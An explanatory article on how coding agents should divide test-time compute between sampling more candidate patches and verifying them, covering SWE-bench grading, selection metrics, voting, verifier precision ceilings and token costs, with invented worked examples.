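# Checking patches versus generating more of them: how coding agents should spend test-time compute

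## What is traded when an agent checks patches instead of writing more?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it open, search and edit a program's source files and run commands. One of its most common jobs is to fix a bug that a user has reported by writing a patch, which is a change to the code. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same bug usually produces a different patch, which occasionally works where the first one failed. An agent can therefore use extra computing time to generate more patches, or to check the ones it already has by running tests or having a model review them. Both use test-time compute, which is computation done when the model answers rather than during its training. They draw on the same budget, and it is not obvious which should get more of it.

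### The repair task and its grading

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual routine, in which the agent works in turns. In each turn it takes one action, such as opening a file, searching for a line of code, editing code or running a test, and the result feeds into the next turn. An attempt ends when the agent submits a patch, which can take 30 or 40 turns or more.

Most of the evidence on repair agents comes from one family of benchmarks, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposals to merge a code change) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that included at least one test which failed before the change and passed after it. Each became a task. On average, the repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000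 lines of code, and the developers' own fix touches about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned subset of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. A task was removed if any of the three found its description too vague or its tests seriously unfair. Most of the tasks in the subset are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the annotators estimated an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django.

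Take a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives that text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests. Once it has submitted a patch, the benchmark software applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. For this task, one of them checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the input in the report.
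- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They catch patches that break something else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets, so a partial fix gets no credit. The tests have flaws serious enough that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, as it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Researchers who study patch selection still define a correct patch as one that passes the tests.

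Scores on a single run are now high. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 18 models working through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks.

### The terms, on four invented tasks

A *rollout* is one complete run of an agent on a task, and it ends in one *candidate* patch. The *generator* is the model together with the agent software it uses to produce candidates. The definition includes the software because the same model scores differently with different software. A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without seeing the hidden tests. It is *execution-based* if it runs code and *execution-free* if it only reads the patch or the record of the rollout.

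Suppose an agent makes four rollouts on each of four tasks, and a verifier picks one candidate per task for submission.

| Task | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Verifier's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | wrong | 1 (correct) |
| B | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | 2 (correct) |
| C | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | 3 (wrong) |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 (wrong) |

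*Pass@1* is the average share of tasks that a single rollout solves. Six of the 16 candidates in the table are correct, so pass@1 is 37.5%. *Coverage* is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, which is three out of four, or 75%. Some papers call it oracle pass@N because a perfect selector would get this score. *Best@N* is the share of tasks solved by the one patch that the verifier picks from N candidates. The verifier picks a correct patch for A and B but an incorrect one for C, and D has no correct candidate, so best@4 is 50%.

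*Headroom recovered* measures how much of the possible gain the verifier obtained:

(best@N − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

For the table, that is 12.5 divided by 37.5, or one third. The figure is negative if the verifier does worse than a random pick, which sometimes happens.

It is not always clear which of these quantities a published score is. The SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that run several rollouts and review them, so a pass@1 score may be listed next to a best@N score.

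### Coverage climbed, selection lagged

Interest in repeated sampling grew after Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rises with the number of attempts. They ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, making up to 250 full, independent multi-turn attempts per issue. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts with DeepSeek covered 29.62% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 26.70% for $51.

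To draw such a curve nobody has to rerun the experiment for every number of attempts. If a task has n candidates of which c are correct, the chance that a random handful of k includes a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaged over the tasks in the table above, this gives coverage of 37.5% for one candidate, 58.3% for two, 68.8% for three and 75% for four. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. Brown and colleagues found a similar shape on real tasks in mathematics and code: coverage often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so that each doubling bought about the same gain.

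The 56% counts the issues on which at least one of 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. Brown and colleagues treat those tests as an automatic verifier, so any issue with a passing patch counts as solved. An agent working on a fresh bug has no such verifier because, as Xia and colleagues point out, developers have not yet written the test that exposes a newly reported issue. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on what selecting among the patches could achieve, and Brown and colleagues did not try to reach it on software.

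On mathematics, Brown and colleagues found a wide gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. On problems from the MATH dataset, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. They tested three practical ways to choose the answer: a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The majority vote gains little because late gains in coverage come from problems the model nearly always gets wrong, where one right answer among a thousand does not change the most common answer.

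*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) generated ten candidate patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. A random pick would have scored 45.8%, while coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, was 69.8%. Its selector, which combined model-written tests with a final choice by a model, scored 57.4%, closing 48% of the gap between a random pick and coverage. When the selector chose among the system's own final patches and those of four leading systems, it scored 66.2%, compared with 60.9% for a random pick and 80.8% coverage. This score was higher mostly because the candidates were better, as the selector closed only 27% of the gap.

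### Why patches resist a majority vote

Voting takes less compute than any other selector, and in mathematics it at least beats a single sample. It works there because the answers are short, so twenty chains of reasoning can differ in every line and still all end in 42. Without short answers, most of the benefit disappears. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), which tested three families of small models, the results of voting over clusters of similar answers kept improving with more samples on mathematics but stayed almost flat on open-ended writing.

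A patch is closer to the open-ended case because the same repair can be written in many ways. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared the correct patches of four models with one another and with the developers' own. In 77.29% of cases, at least two of the correct solutions were different, and in 11.21% the four models and the developers each wrote a different one. Correct patches therefore split the vote, and a wrong patch shared by several rollouts can win. If no two candidates match, each gets one vote and the tie-break is in effect a random pick, so the expected score is pass@1 regardless of the number of candidates.

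Some of the variety among patches is superficial, and software can remove it. Xia and colleagues parse the code before and after each patch into a syntax tree, write it out again in a standard form without comments, and count votes on the difference between the two versions. But repairs that use different logic still count as different patches. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested exact-match voting on patches that six different systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. The vote solved 384 of the 500 issues, compared with an average of 388 for a random pick and 443 for a perfect selector.

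Agreement between candidate patches provides some evidence that they are correct, but exact matching measures it poorly. Yang and colleagues grouped candidates by the files they touch and the identifiers they edit, then picked one patch from the strongest group. This solved 421 issues and captured 60% of the headroom, without running a test or calling a model. Combining edits shared by several candidates into new patches raised the total to 426. In one Django task, all six candidates had failed, some because they fixed only one half of the bug and some because they fixed only the other, but the combined patch passed.

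Six systems from different makers probably make more varied mistakes than six runs of one agent, so this result may overstate how much agreement helps. The gain looks smaller with repeated runs of a single agent. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that consensus among parallel samples added 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5 in the SWE-agent software, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

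A majority vote can still be a good last step when the pool of patches is large and something else has already removed many of the wrong ones. In *Co-PatcheR* (2025), a repair system built from small models wrote 60 patches per issue and used tests to filter them. A majority vote among the remaining patches then scored 46.00%, compared with 45.00% for a ranking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36.40% for a trained scoring model. But voting doesn't check what a patch does, and the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that it favors whatever the underlying model is biased towards, right or wrong.

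### Complements first, substitutes at the margin

Generating candidate patches and checking them start out as complements, because neither raises the score without the other. With only one candidate, a verifier has nothing to choose from. It can reject the patch, but that doesn't solve the issue. If an agent generates ten candidates and has no verifier, its expected score stays at pass@1, and nine tenths of the money spent generating them is wasted.

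Checking patches and generating more of them become substitutes once a system does some of each. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the verifier selects it if it does. CodeMonkeys had coverage of 69.8% and a score of 57.4%, so its selector found a correct patch on about 82% of the tasks that had one. To gain one more point, its developers could raise that 82% to about 84% with the same candidates, or keep the same selection rate and raise coverage by about 1.2 points. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of extra candidates, because most tasks that are still unsolved are hard, and new rollouts on them produce many wrong patches for each correct one. Ehrlich and colleagues warn that generating more candidates can make selection harder.

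The number of candidates an agent gives up by checking depends on r, the compute needed to check one candidate once divided by the compute needed to generate one. Generating N candidates and checking each one k times uses as much compute as N(1 + kr) rollouts. If a check takes half as much compute as a rollout, a budget of 12 rollouts covers 12 unchecked candidates, 8 candidates checked once each, or 6 checked twice each.

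An agent with a fixed compute budget and a verifier can spend its next unit of compute on generating another candidate patch or on checking the existing candidates more thoroughly. The question is which solves more issues. A fair test compares a verifier that uses more compute with a lighter one that chooses from a larger pool of patches, with total compute held equal. Comparing best@10 with pass@1 doesn't answer the question, because best@10 uses ten rollouts plus checking and pass@1 uses a single rollout. Comparing the two verifiers on the same ten patches is also insufficient, because it leaves out the extra patches that could have been generated with the compute the lighter verifier saves.

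## When can checking replace sampling in principle?

Elementary probability is enough to compare checking with sampling in theory. The result depends on how often the generator is right, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong patches, and how much compute each check takes.

### The success formula

Take a single task and a generator whose candidates are each correct with probability p, the solve rate. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t (the true-accept rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false-accept rate). It judges N candidates, and the system submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing and fails the task. Iyengar derives the exact chance of success under these rules, assuming that the candidates for a given task are independent of one another. It needs two quantities:

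- a = tp is the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate at all, right or wrong.

The chance of submitting a correct patch is then

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The bracket on the right is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates, since it rejects one candidate with probability 1 − s and all N with probability (1 − s)^N. The fraction a/s is the verifier's precision, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct. The two multiply because shuffling the candidates and submitting the first one accepted is the same as picking an accepted candidate at random, and that pick is correct with probability a/s wherever it falls in the order.

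As N grows, the chance of accepting a patch approaches 1, while precision stays constant. Success therefore approaches a/s, even though coverage approaches 100%. This limit on success is the *precision ceiling*.

The ceiling is easier to read as odds:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f

If a generator writes a correct patch three times in ten, the odds that a patch is correct are 3 to 7. A verifier that accepts correct patches three times as often as wrong ones triples those odds to 9 to 7, so about 56% of the patches it accepts are correct. Sampling more candidates doesn't change that percentage, and only a better generator or a more discriminating verifier can raise it.

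False rejections do less damage than false acceptances because sampling more patches can make up for only the false rejections. If a verifier becomes stricter so that t and f both halve, the ceiling stays the same and the system needs about twice as many candidates to approach it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, established this limit for code. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which solutions were correct. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many solutions that passed the original tests were wrong.

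Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by a wrong solution that passes the check. When they set that harm at four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free compute. SWE-bench gives a wrong patch and a missing patch the same score of zero, so it rewards attempts that a cautious developer would rather not receive.

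### The same budget, with a free check and a thorough one

With a budget of B patches and checks that each cost r times as much as a patch, N candidates checked k times each must satisfy

N(1 + kr) ≤ B

Suppose the generator solves a task with probability 0.3, and two verifiers are available. Both accept 90% of correct patches. The free check also accepts 30% of wrong ones. The thorough check accepts only 15% of wrong ones, but it costs as much as writing a patch, so each checked candidate uses up two units of the budget. The formula gives these success rates:

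| Budget, in patches | Candidates with the free check | Success | Candidates with the thorough check | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.61 |
| No limit | – | 0.56 | – | 0.72 |

Up to a budget of six, the worse verifier gives better results because it has twice as many patches to choose from. With four candidates, the worse verifier reaches 93% of its ceiling, and the next four add less than four points. The thorough verifier overtakes it at a budget of eight and keeps improving, reaching 0.70 at a budget of 16.

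At a budget of eight, the agent trades coverage for better selection when it uses the thorough check instead of the free one. Its pool contains a correct patch 76% of the time, compared with 94% under the free check. But when the pool does contain one, the agent submits a correct patch 80% of the time rather than 59%.

In this model, checking can replace sampling once the lighter verifier is close to its ceiling, if the heavier one has a higher ratio of true to false acceptances. How soon that happens depends on how much compute the heavier verifier uses. If it used as much as generating three patches instead of one, it would not overtake the lighter verifier, which uses none, until a budget of 16.

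The crossover also depends on what the system does when every candidate fails the check. With a single candidate, either check in the example lowers success from 0.30 to 0.27 because it sometimes rejects a correct patch. Iyengar measured a larger drop on SWE-bench Verified, from 32.5% to 25.1%, when a model-based verifier filtered single rollouts. A system can avoid this loss by submitting a random candidate when the verifier rejects them all. With this fallback, the thorough check moves slightly ahead at a budget of six (0.556 against 0.553).

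Generating patches one at a time changes the calculation more. A system that stops at the first accepted patch has the same success rate as one that generates the whole pool, but it uses less compute. With a limit of eight candidates, the free check would reach a success rate of 0.56 using about 2.1 patches on average. With a limit of four, the thorough check would reach 0.61 using the equivalent of 4.5 patches on average, including the checks. This approach takes longer, though, because the candidates can no longer run in parallel.

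### Uneven tasks and shared mistakes

The worked example treats every task as equally hard, but real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH dataset. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

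Uneven difficulty lowers the precision ceiling as well as coverage. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval using two groups of tasks: 58% are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, the formula gives a ceiling of 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, or 72% overall. If every task had the average solve rate of 0.56, the ceiling would be 84%.

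Later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks, where most of the solutions that pass are wrong. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong therefore rose with the number of attempts.

The reliability of a verifier also varies from problem to problem. A project's existing tests may catch every bad fix for one bug and none for another, because nobody wrote a test for that part of the code. Iyengar found this pattern with the public tests in CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. On most problems no wrong program passed the tests, but on a few problems many did.

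The table below shows how much this matters in the worked example. It keeps the average rates the same and changes only how they vary across tasks. In the second row, half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.6 and the other half are unsolvable. In the third row, every wrong patch passes the free check on 30% of tasks and the thorough check on 15%, and each check rejects every wrong patch on the remaining tasks.

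| Spread across tasks | Free check at a budget of 8 | Thorough check at a budget of 8 | Ceilings, free and thorough | Budget at which the thorough check takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks alike | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 and 0.72 | 8 |
| Half the tasks unsolvable | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 and 0.45 | 6 |
| False acceptances on a few tasks | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.78 and 0.89 | 14 |

When sampling produces no correct candidates for half the tasks, better checking overtakes more sampling sooner, but its advantage at the ceiling is about 4 points instead of 16. Neither verifier can help on those tasks, and the free check already does well on the rest. When the false acceptances are concentrated in a few tasks, more sampling stays worthwhile for longer, because the free check makes no false acceptances on the other tasks and each extra candidate there is another chance to find a correct patch. An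 average false-accept rate is therefore not enough to plan a budget, since two verifiers with the same average can require opposite decisions.

Mixing in a second generator gives limited help on hard tasks because different models tend to fail on the same ones. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two models produced a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Coding agents also share failures. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar collected.

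The formula also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, but near-identical patches are not. Ten copies of one wrong fix are effectively a single candidate, and a verifier that accepts one copy will probably accept them all. Iyengar does not model this dependence and warns that it may bias predictions, especially for large pools.

### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers score each candidate instead of passing or failing it, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. Unlike a fixed threshold, this always leaves a candidate to submit. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring of 16 rollouts beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points.

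Top-score selection also has a ceiling. The best of 50 scores is usually higher than the best of two, so a larger pool pushes the choice towards the top of the verifier's scale. As the pool grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct patches among those with the very highest scores, and how well the verifier ranks the other patches stops mattering.

The table gives an example with two invented scorers, again with a solve rate of 0.3. It shows the share of correct patches and the share of wrong patches that each scorer puts in each band.

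| Score | Cautious scorer, correct patches | Cautious scorer, wrong patches | Generous scorer, correct patches | Generous scorer, wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Middle | 50% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 5% | 75% |

The generous scorer ranks a correct patch above a wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with about 81% for the cautious scorer (counting a tie as half). The generous scorer also selects a correct patch slightly more often from small pools, by 45% to 43% with two candidates and 58% to 56% with four. With eight candidates, the cautious scorer leads by 67% to 63%. In larger pools, the generous scorer gains almost nothing, while the cautious scorer, whose high scores are rare but more often right, reaches 77%.

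In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the general version using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the pass mark moves from strict to lenient. The curve's slope at the strict end is the ratio of the true-accept rate to the false-accept rate when only the highest scores pass. The limit for picking the top-scoring answer is the earlier precision ceiling, with this slope in place of t/f. If some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer can, the limit is 100%.

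Results with a few candidates are therefore a poor guide to results with many. Dorner and colleagues show that, whatever the results with a few candidates, one verifier could produce almost the same results and end up at 0% accuracy as candidates are added, while another could end up at 100%. They observed a milder case on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well when choosing from a few answers, but the larger one did better as the number of answers grew.

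They also compared top-score selection with a system that samples until one answer clears a fixed pass mark. Both methods have the same limit. At equal average compute, the pass-mark system performs at least as well, as long as the ROC curve has the usual shape, in which the slope never increases as the pass mark gets more lenient. This is because it uses less compute when it stops early, while top-score selection always generates the whole pool first.

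Verifiers for code differ in how many candidates they can choose from before the score stops improving. *SWE-World* (2026) compares several on the same rollouts for SWE-bench Verified. With its own verifier, a model that predicts the contents of a test report, the score rose from 55.0% with one candidate to 68.2% with eight, and was still rising. With a smaller verifier from an earlier project, R2E-Gym, the score stopped improving at around five candidates and finished at 59.4%. By Dorner and colleagues' argument, eight candidates are too few to tell where either score would end up if more were added.

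*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that reward models score programs too highly when they look right but fail on basic behavior, for example because of a wrong division operator. On single-file Python tasks, the programs removed by a preliminary filter that takes little compute had been ranked about 31 places too high on average. Removing them before the ranking helped, because top-score selection fails when a nearly correct program ranks first.

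A scorer that works well on one kind of task can work badly on another. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines the outputs of many judges and reward models into one score. Iyengar used this combined score to pick answers from pools of 4 to 64. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge call per answer.

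### Asking the verifier again

A system can also use more compute for checking by running the same verifier several times on each candidate and taking a majority vote. Repeated voting only makes sense for verifiers with some randomness, such as a language model judge, because rerunning a fixed set of tests on the same patch normally gives the same verdict.

Repeating a check would work well if the verdicts were independent. Taking the majority vote of three independent runs of the free check from the worked example would raise its true-accept rate from 0.90 to 0.97 and cut its false-accept rate from 0.30 to 0.22, lifting the ceiling from 56% to 66%. But a judge that wrongly accepts a patch once is likely to accept it again, so a majority vote reinforces the verdict the judge usually gives, even when it is wrong.

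Iyengar gives the exact condition for when this backfires. Let T_k and F_k be the true- and false-accept rates of a majority vote over k calls, with k odd so that there are no ties. Compared with one call, k calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In words, voting lowers the ceiling when it inflates false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, the solve rate is 0.4. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers on every call and the other 10% on none. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing enough to pass three calls in four, and the rest pass one call in twenty. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a vote over very many calls accepts all of the convincing ones, or 60%. The true-accept rate stays at 90%, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

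But the ceiling can rise even when false acceptances increase. If the judge instead accepted each correct answer six times in ten, a long vote would raise the true-accept rate from 60% to 100%. This would outweigh the increase in false acceptances and raise the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

Both outcomes are possible with real judges. Iyengar used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight language-model judges that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random, and a majority vote over one, three, five or nine calls decided whether to accept each answer.

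On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so false acceptances grew faster in relative terms. The success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, depending on pool size. The extra calls helped little because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

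On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. But these comparisons hold the number of candidates fixed, so they don't account for the compute used by the eight extra calls.

A common way to estimate what a panel of judges is worth is to convert it into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, the number is

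k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had 100 human answers to compare against. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

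*SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, similarly found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat each of its members, so a panel with an effective size of two or three votes can still be useful, even though most of its calls are wasted.

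Giving better judges more weight helps when the judges differ a lot in quality. The verifiers that Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined differed in success rate by up to 37.5 points, and weights learned from correct labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Kohli's judges were about equally accurate, and weighting them recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost to correlated errors.

Asking a model about specific errors can catch more wrong solutions than repeatedly asking whether the whole solution is right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a model on solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with a target of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. When the model voted 16 times on whether each whole solution was right, it caught none of the 58 wrong ones. At least two of the 100 valid solutions used for calibration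 had all 16 votes against them, so no pass mark could reject any solutions and still meet the target. When the model first proposed specific errors and then voted 16 times on whether each one was real, it caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. This method takes more calls because the model must vote on each proposed error separately, but the extra calls provide new information.

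### Stronger generators fool the same checks more often

The false-accept rate, treated so far as a fixed property of the verifier, also depends on which model wrote the patches. Iyengar measured it for 17 models on HumanEval, again with the original tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ suite as the ground truth. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across the models, the false-accept rate rose with pass@1, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

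This result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models produce more false positives, because the two papers measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which sets the ceiling, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong solutions that pass, which is the false-accept rate f in the formula. Suppose a weak model writes 100 solutions, of which 10 are correct, and 4 of the 90 wrong ones pass the tests. Its false-accept rate is about 4%, but 4 of its 14 passing solutions are wrong, or 29%. If a strong model writes 100 solutions, of which 90 are correct, and 3 of the 10 wrong ones pass, its false-accept rate is 30%, but only 3 of its 93 passing solutions are wrong, or about 3%.

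Language-model judges show the same weakness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks correct.

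Difficulty mostly affected how often the judges rejected correct answers. They did this more on harder problems, often because they had worked out their own answer and got it wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

When a verifier gives scores, part of the problem is where the pass mark is set. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When the pass mark was adjusted so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would give. A fixed set of tests can't be adjusted this way because it has no pass mark.

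A better generator can therefore cancel much of the benefit of a good verifier. In the worked example, the thorough check has a ceiling of 72% at a solve rate of 0.3. If the solve rate doubled to 0.6 and the false-accept rate stayed at 0.15, the ceiling would rise to 90%. If the false-accept rate also tripled to 0.45, the ceiling would be 75%. Error rates measured on an older model's patches will overstate how useful checking is for the next model, so they need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

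## What does checking a patch cost next to writing one?

The worked example in the previous section set the cost ratio r at 0 for one verifier and 1 for the other. Real checks span that whole range, and the ratio for a single check can be near 0 or near 1 depending on which costs it includes.

### What a fair account includes

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and papers on patch selection usually measure compute in tokens. A model that acts as a verifier uses tokens to read a candidate and to write its verdict. The full record of a rollout can run to 50,000 tokens, while the issue and the finished patch might take 2,000. For a rollout of that length, r, the ratio of tokens used for checking to tokens used for writing, is about 1 if the verifier reads the whole record and about 0.04 if it reads only the issue and the patch.

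Writing new tests also takes tokens, but a system can write one set per issue and use it on every candidate, so the number of test-writing tokens per candidate falls as the pool grows.

Running tests takes machine time. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system that runs every candidate patch in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the repository and its software) so that files left behind by one patch can't affect the next. Starting containers is slow, so the system keeps a pool of them ready. Somebody also has to build a working environment for each project. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that verifiers that only read code avoid this set-up but can be less reliable.

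Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how many tokens and how much time an agent uses when it can run code as it works, and when it can't. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Code used about 63,000 tokens and 573 seconds per task when they told it not to run tests and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled. With free use of tests, it used 167,000 tokens and 1,234 seconds. OpenAI's Codex used about 540,000 tokens and 12 minutes either way. Test output stays in the agent's conversation, which made a large difference to Claude Code's short conversations and almost none to Codex's long ones. When a system runs tests after the rollout instead, a simple script can read the results, so the check uses machine time but no tokens.

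Each stage of generating and checking patches adds delay, even if it uses no tokens. A system can generate 16 candidates in parallel and check them in parallel, but a filter that compares candidates can't start until the slowest rollout finishes, and the tests can't start until the filter finishes.

The last item is the discount for cached input. An agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every turn, and most of that text is unchanged. Providers can store the results of processing the repeated text and charge less for reusing them. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this cuts the price of that text by roughly 90% and the delay by up to 80%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching lowered the total bill for agent sessions by 41% to 80%, depending on the provider.

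Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, give a formula for the bill that reproduced most of their Claude Code charges to within a few percent:

bill = input price × (uncached tokens + 1.25 × tokens written to the cache + 0.1 × tokens read from it) + output price × tokens generated

Writing to the cache costs slightly more than ordinary input, and reading from it costs far less. Cache reads and writes still made up about 80% of the bill. A verifier running on a different model from the generator can't reuse the generator's cache, so its first read of a rollout costs the full price.

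### Where a million tokens go

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, published one of the few detailed accounts of what checking costs. Their main case is DeepSWE-Preview, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which made 16 rollouts on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Generating the 16 candidates took about 850,000 tokens per task, or 53,000 each. The standard workflow for choosing among them took about 1,035,000. It follows a design from the R2E-Gym project and has four stages:

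1. A verifier model reads all 16 rollouts in full and scores them, and the system keeps the best eight. Each reading takes 51,700 tokens, for a total of 827,000.
2. The system runs existing tests on the eight patches to see whether they break anything. This takes no tokens.
3. A second agent writes new tests for the issue, and the system runs them on the remaining patches. Writing the tests takes about 244,000 tokens. The totals imply that about 85% of tasks get this far, so the average is 208,000.
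4. The system submits the surviving patch with the highest score from the first stage. It has stored the scores, so this takes no tokens either.

Checking therefore takes about 65,000 tokens per candidate, which makes r about 1.22. The tokens used to check all 16 candidates could instead have generated 19 or 20 more rollouts, bringing the pool to about 35.

The value of r also depends on the size of the pool, because the system writes the tests only once. One reading costs 0.97 of a rollout and the tests cost 3.9 rollouts on average, so for N candidates

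r ≈ 0.97 + 3.9/N

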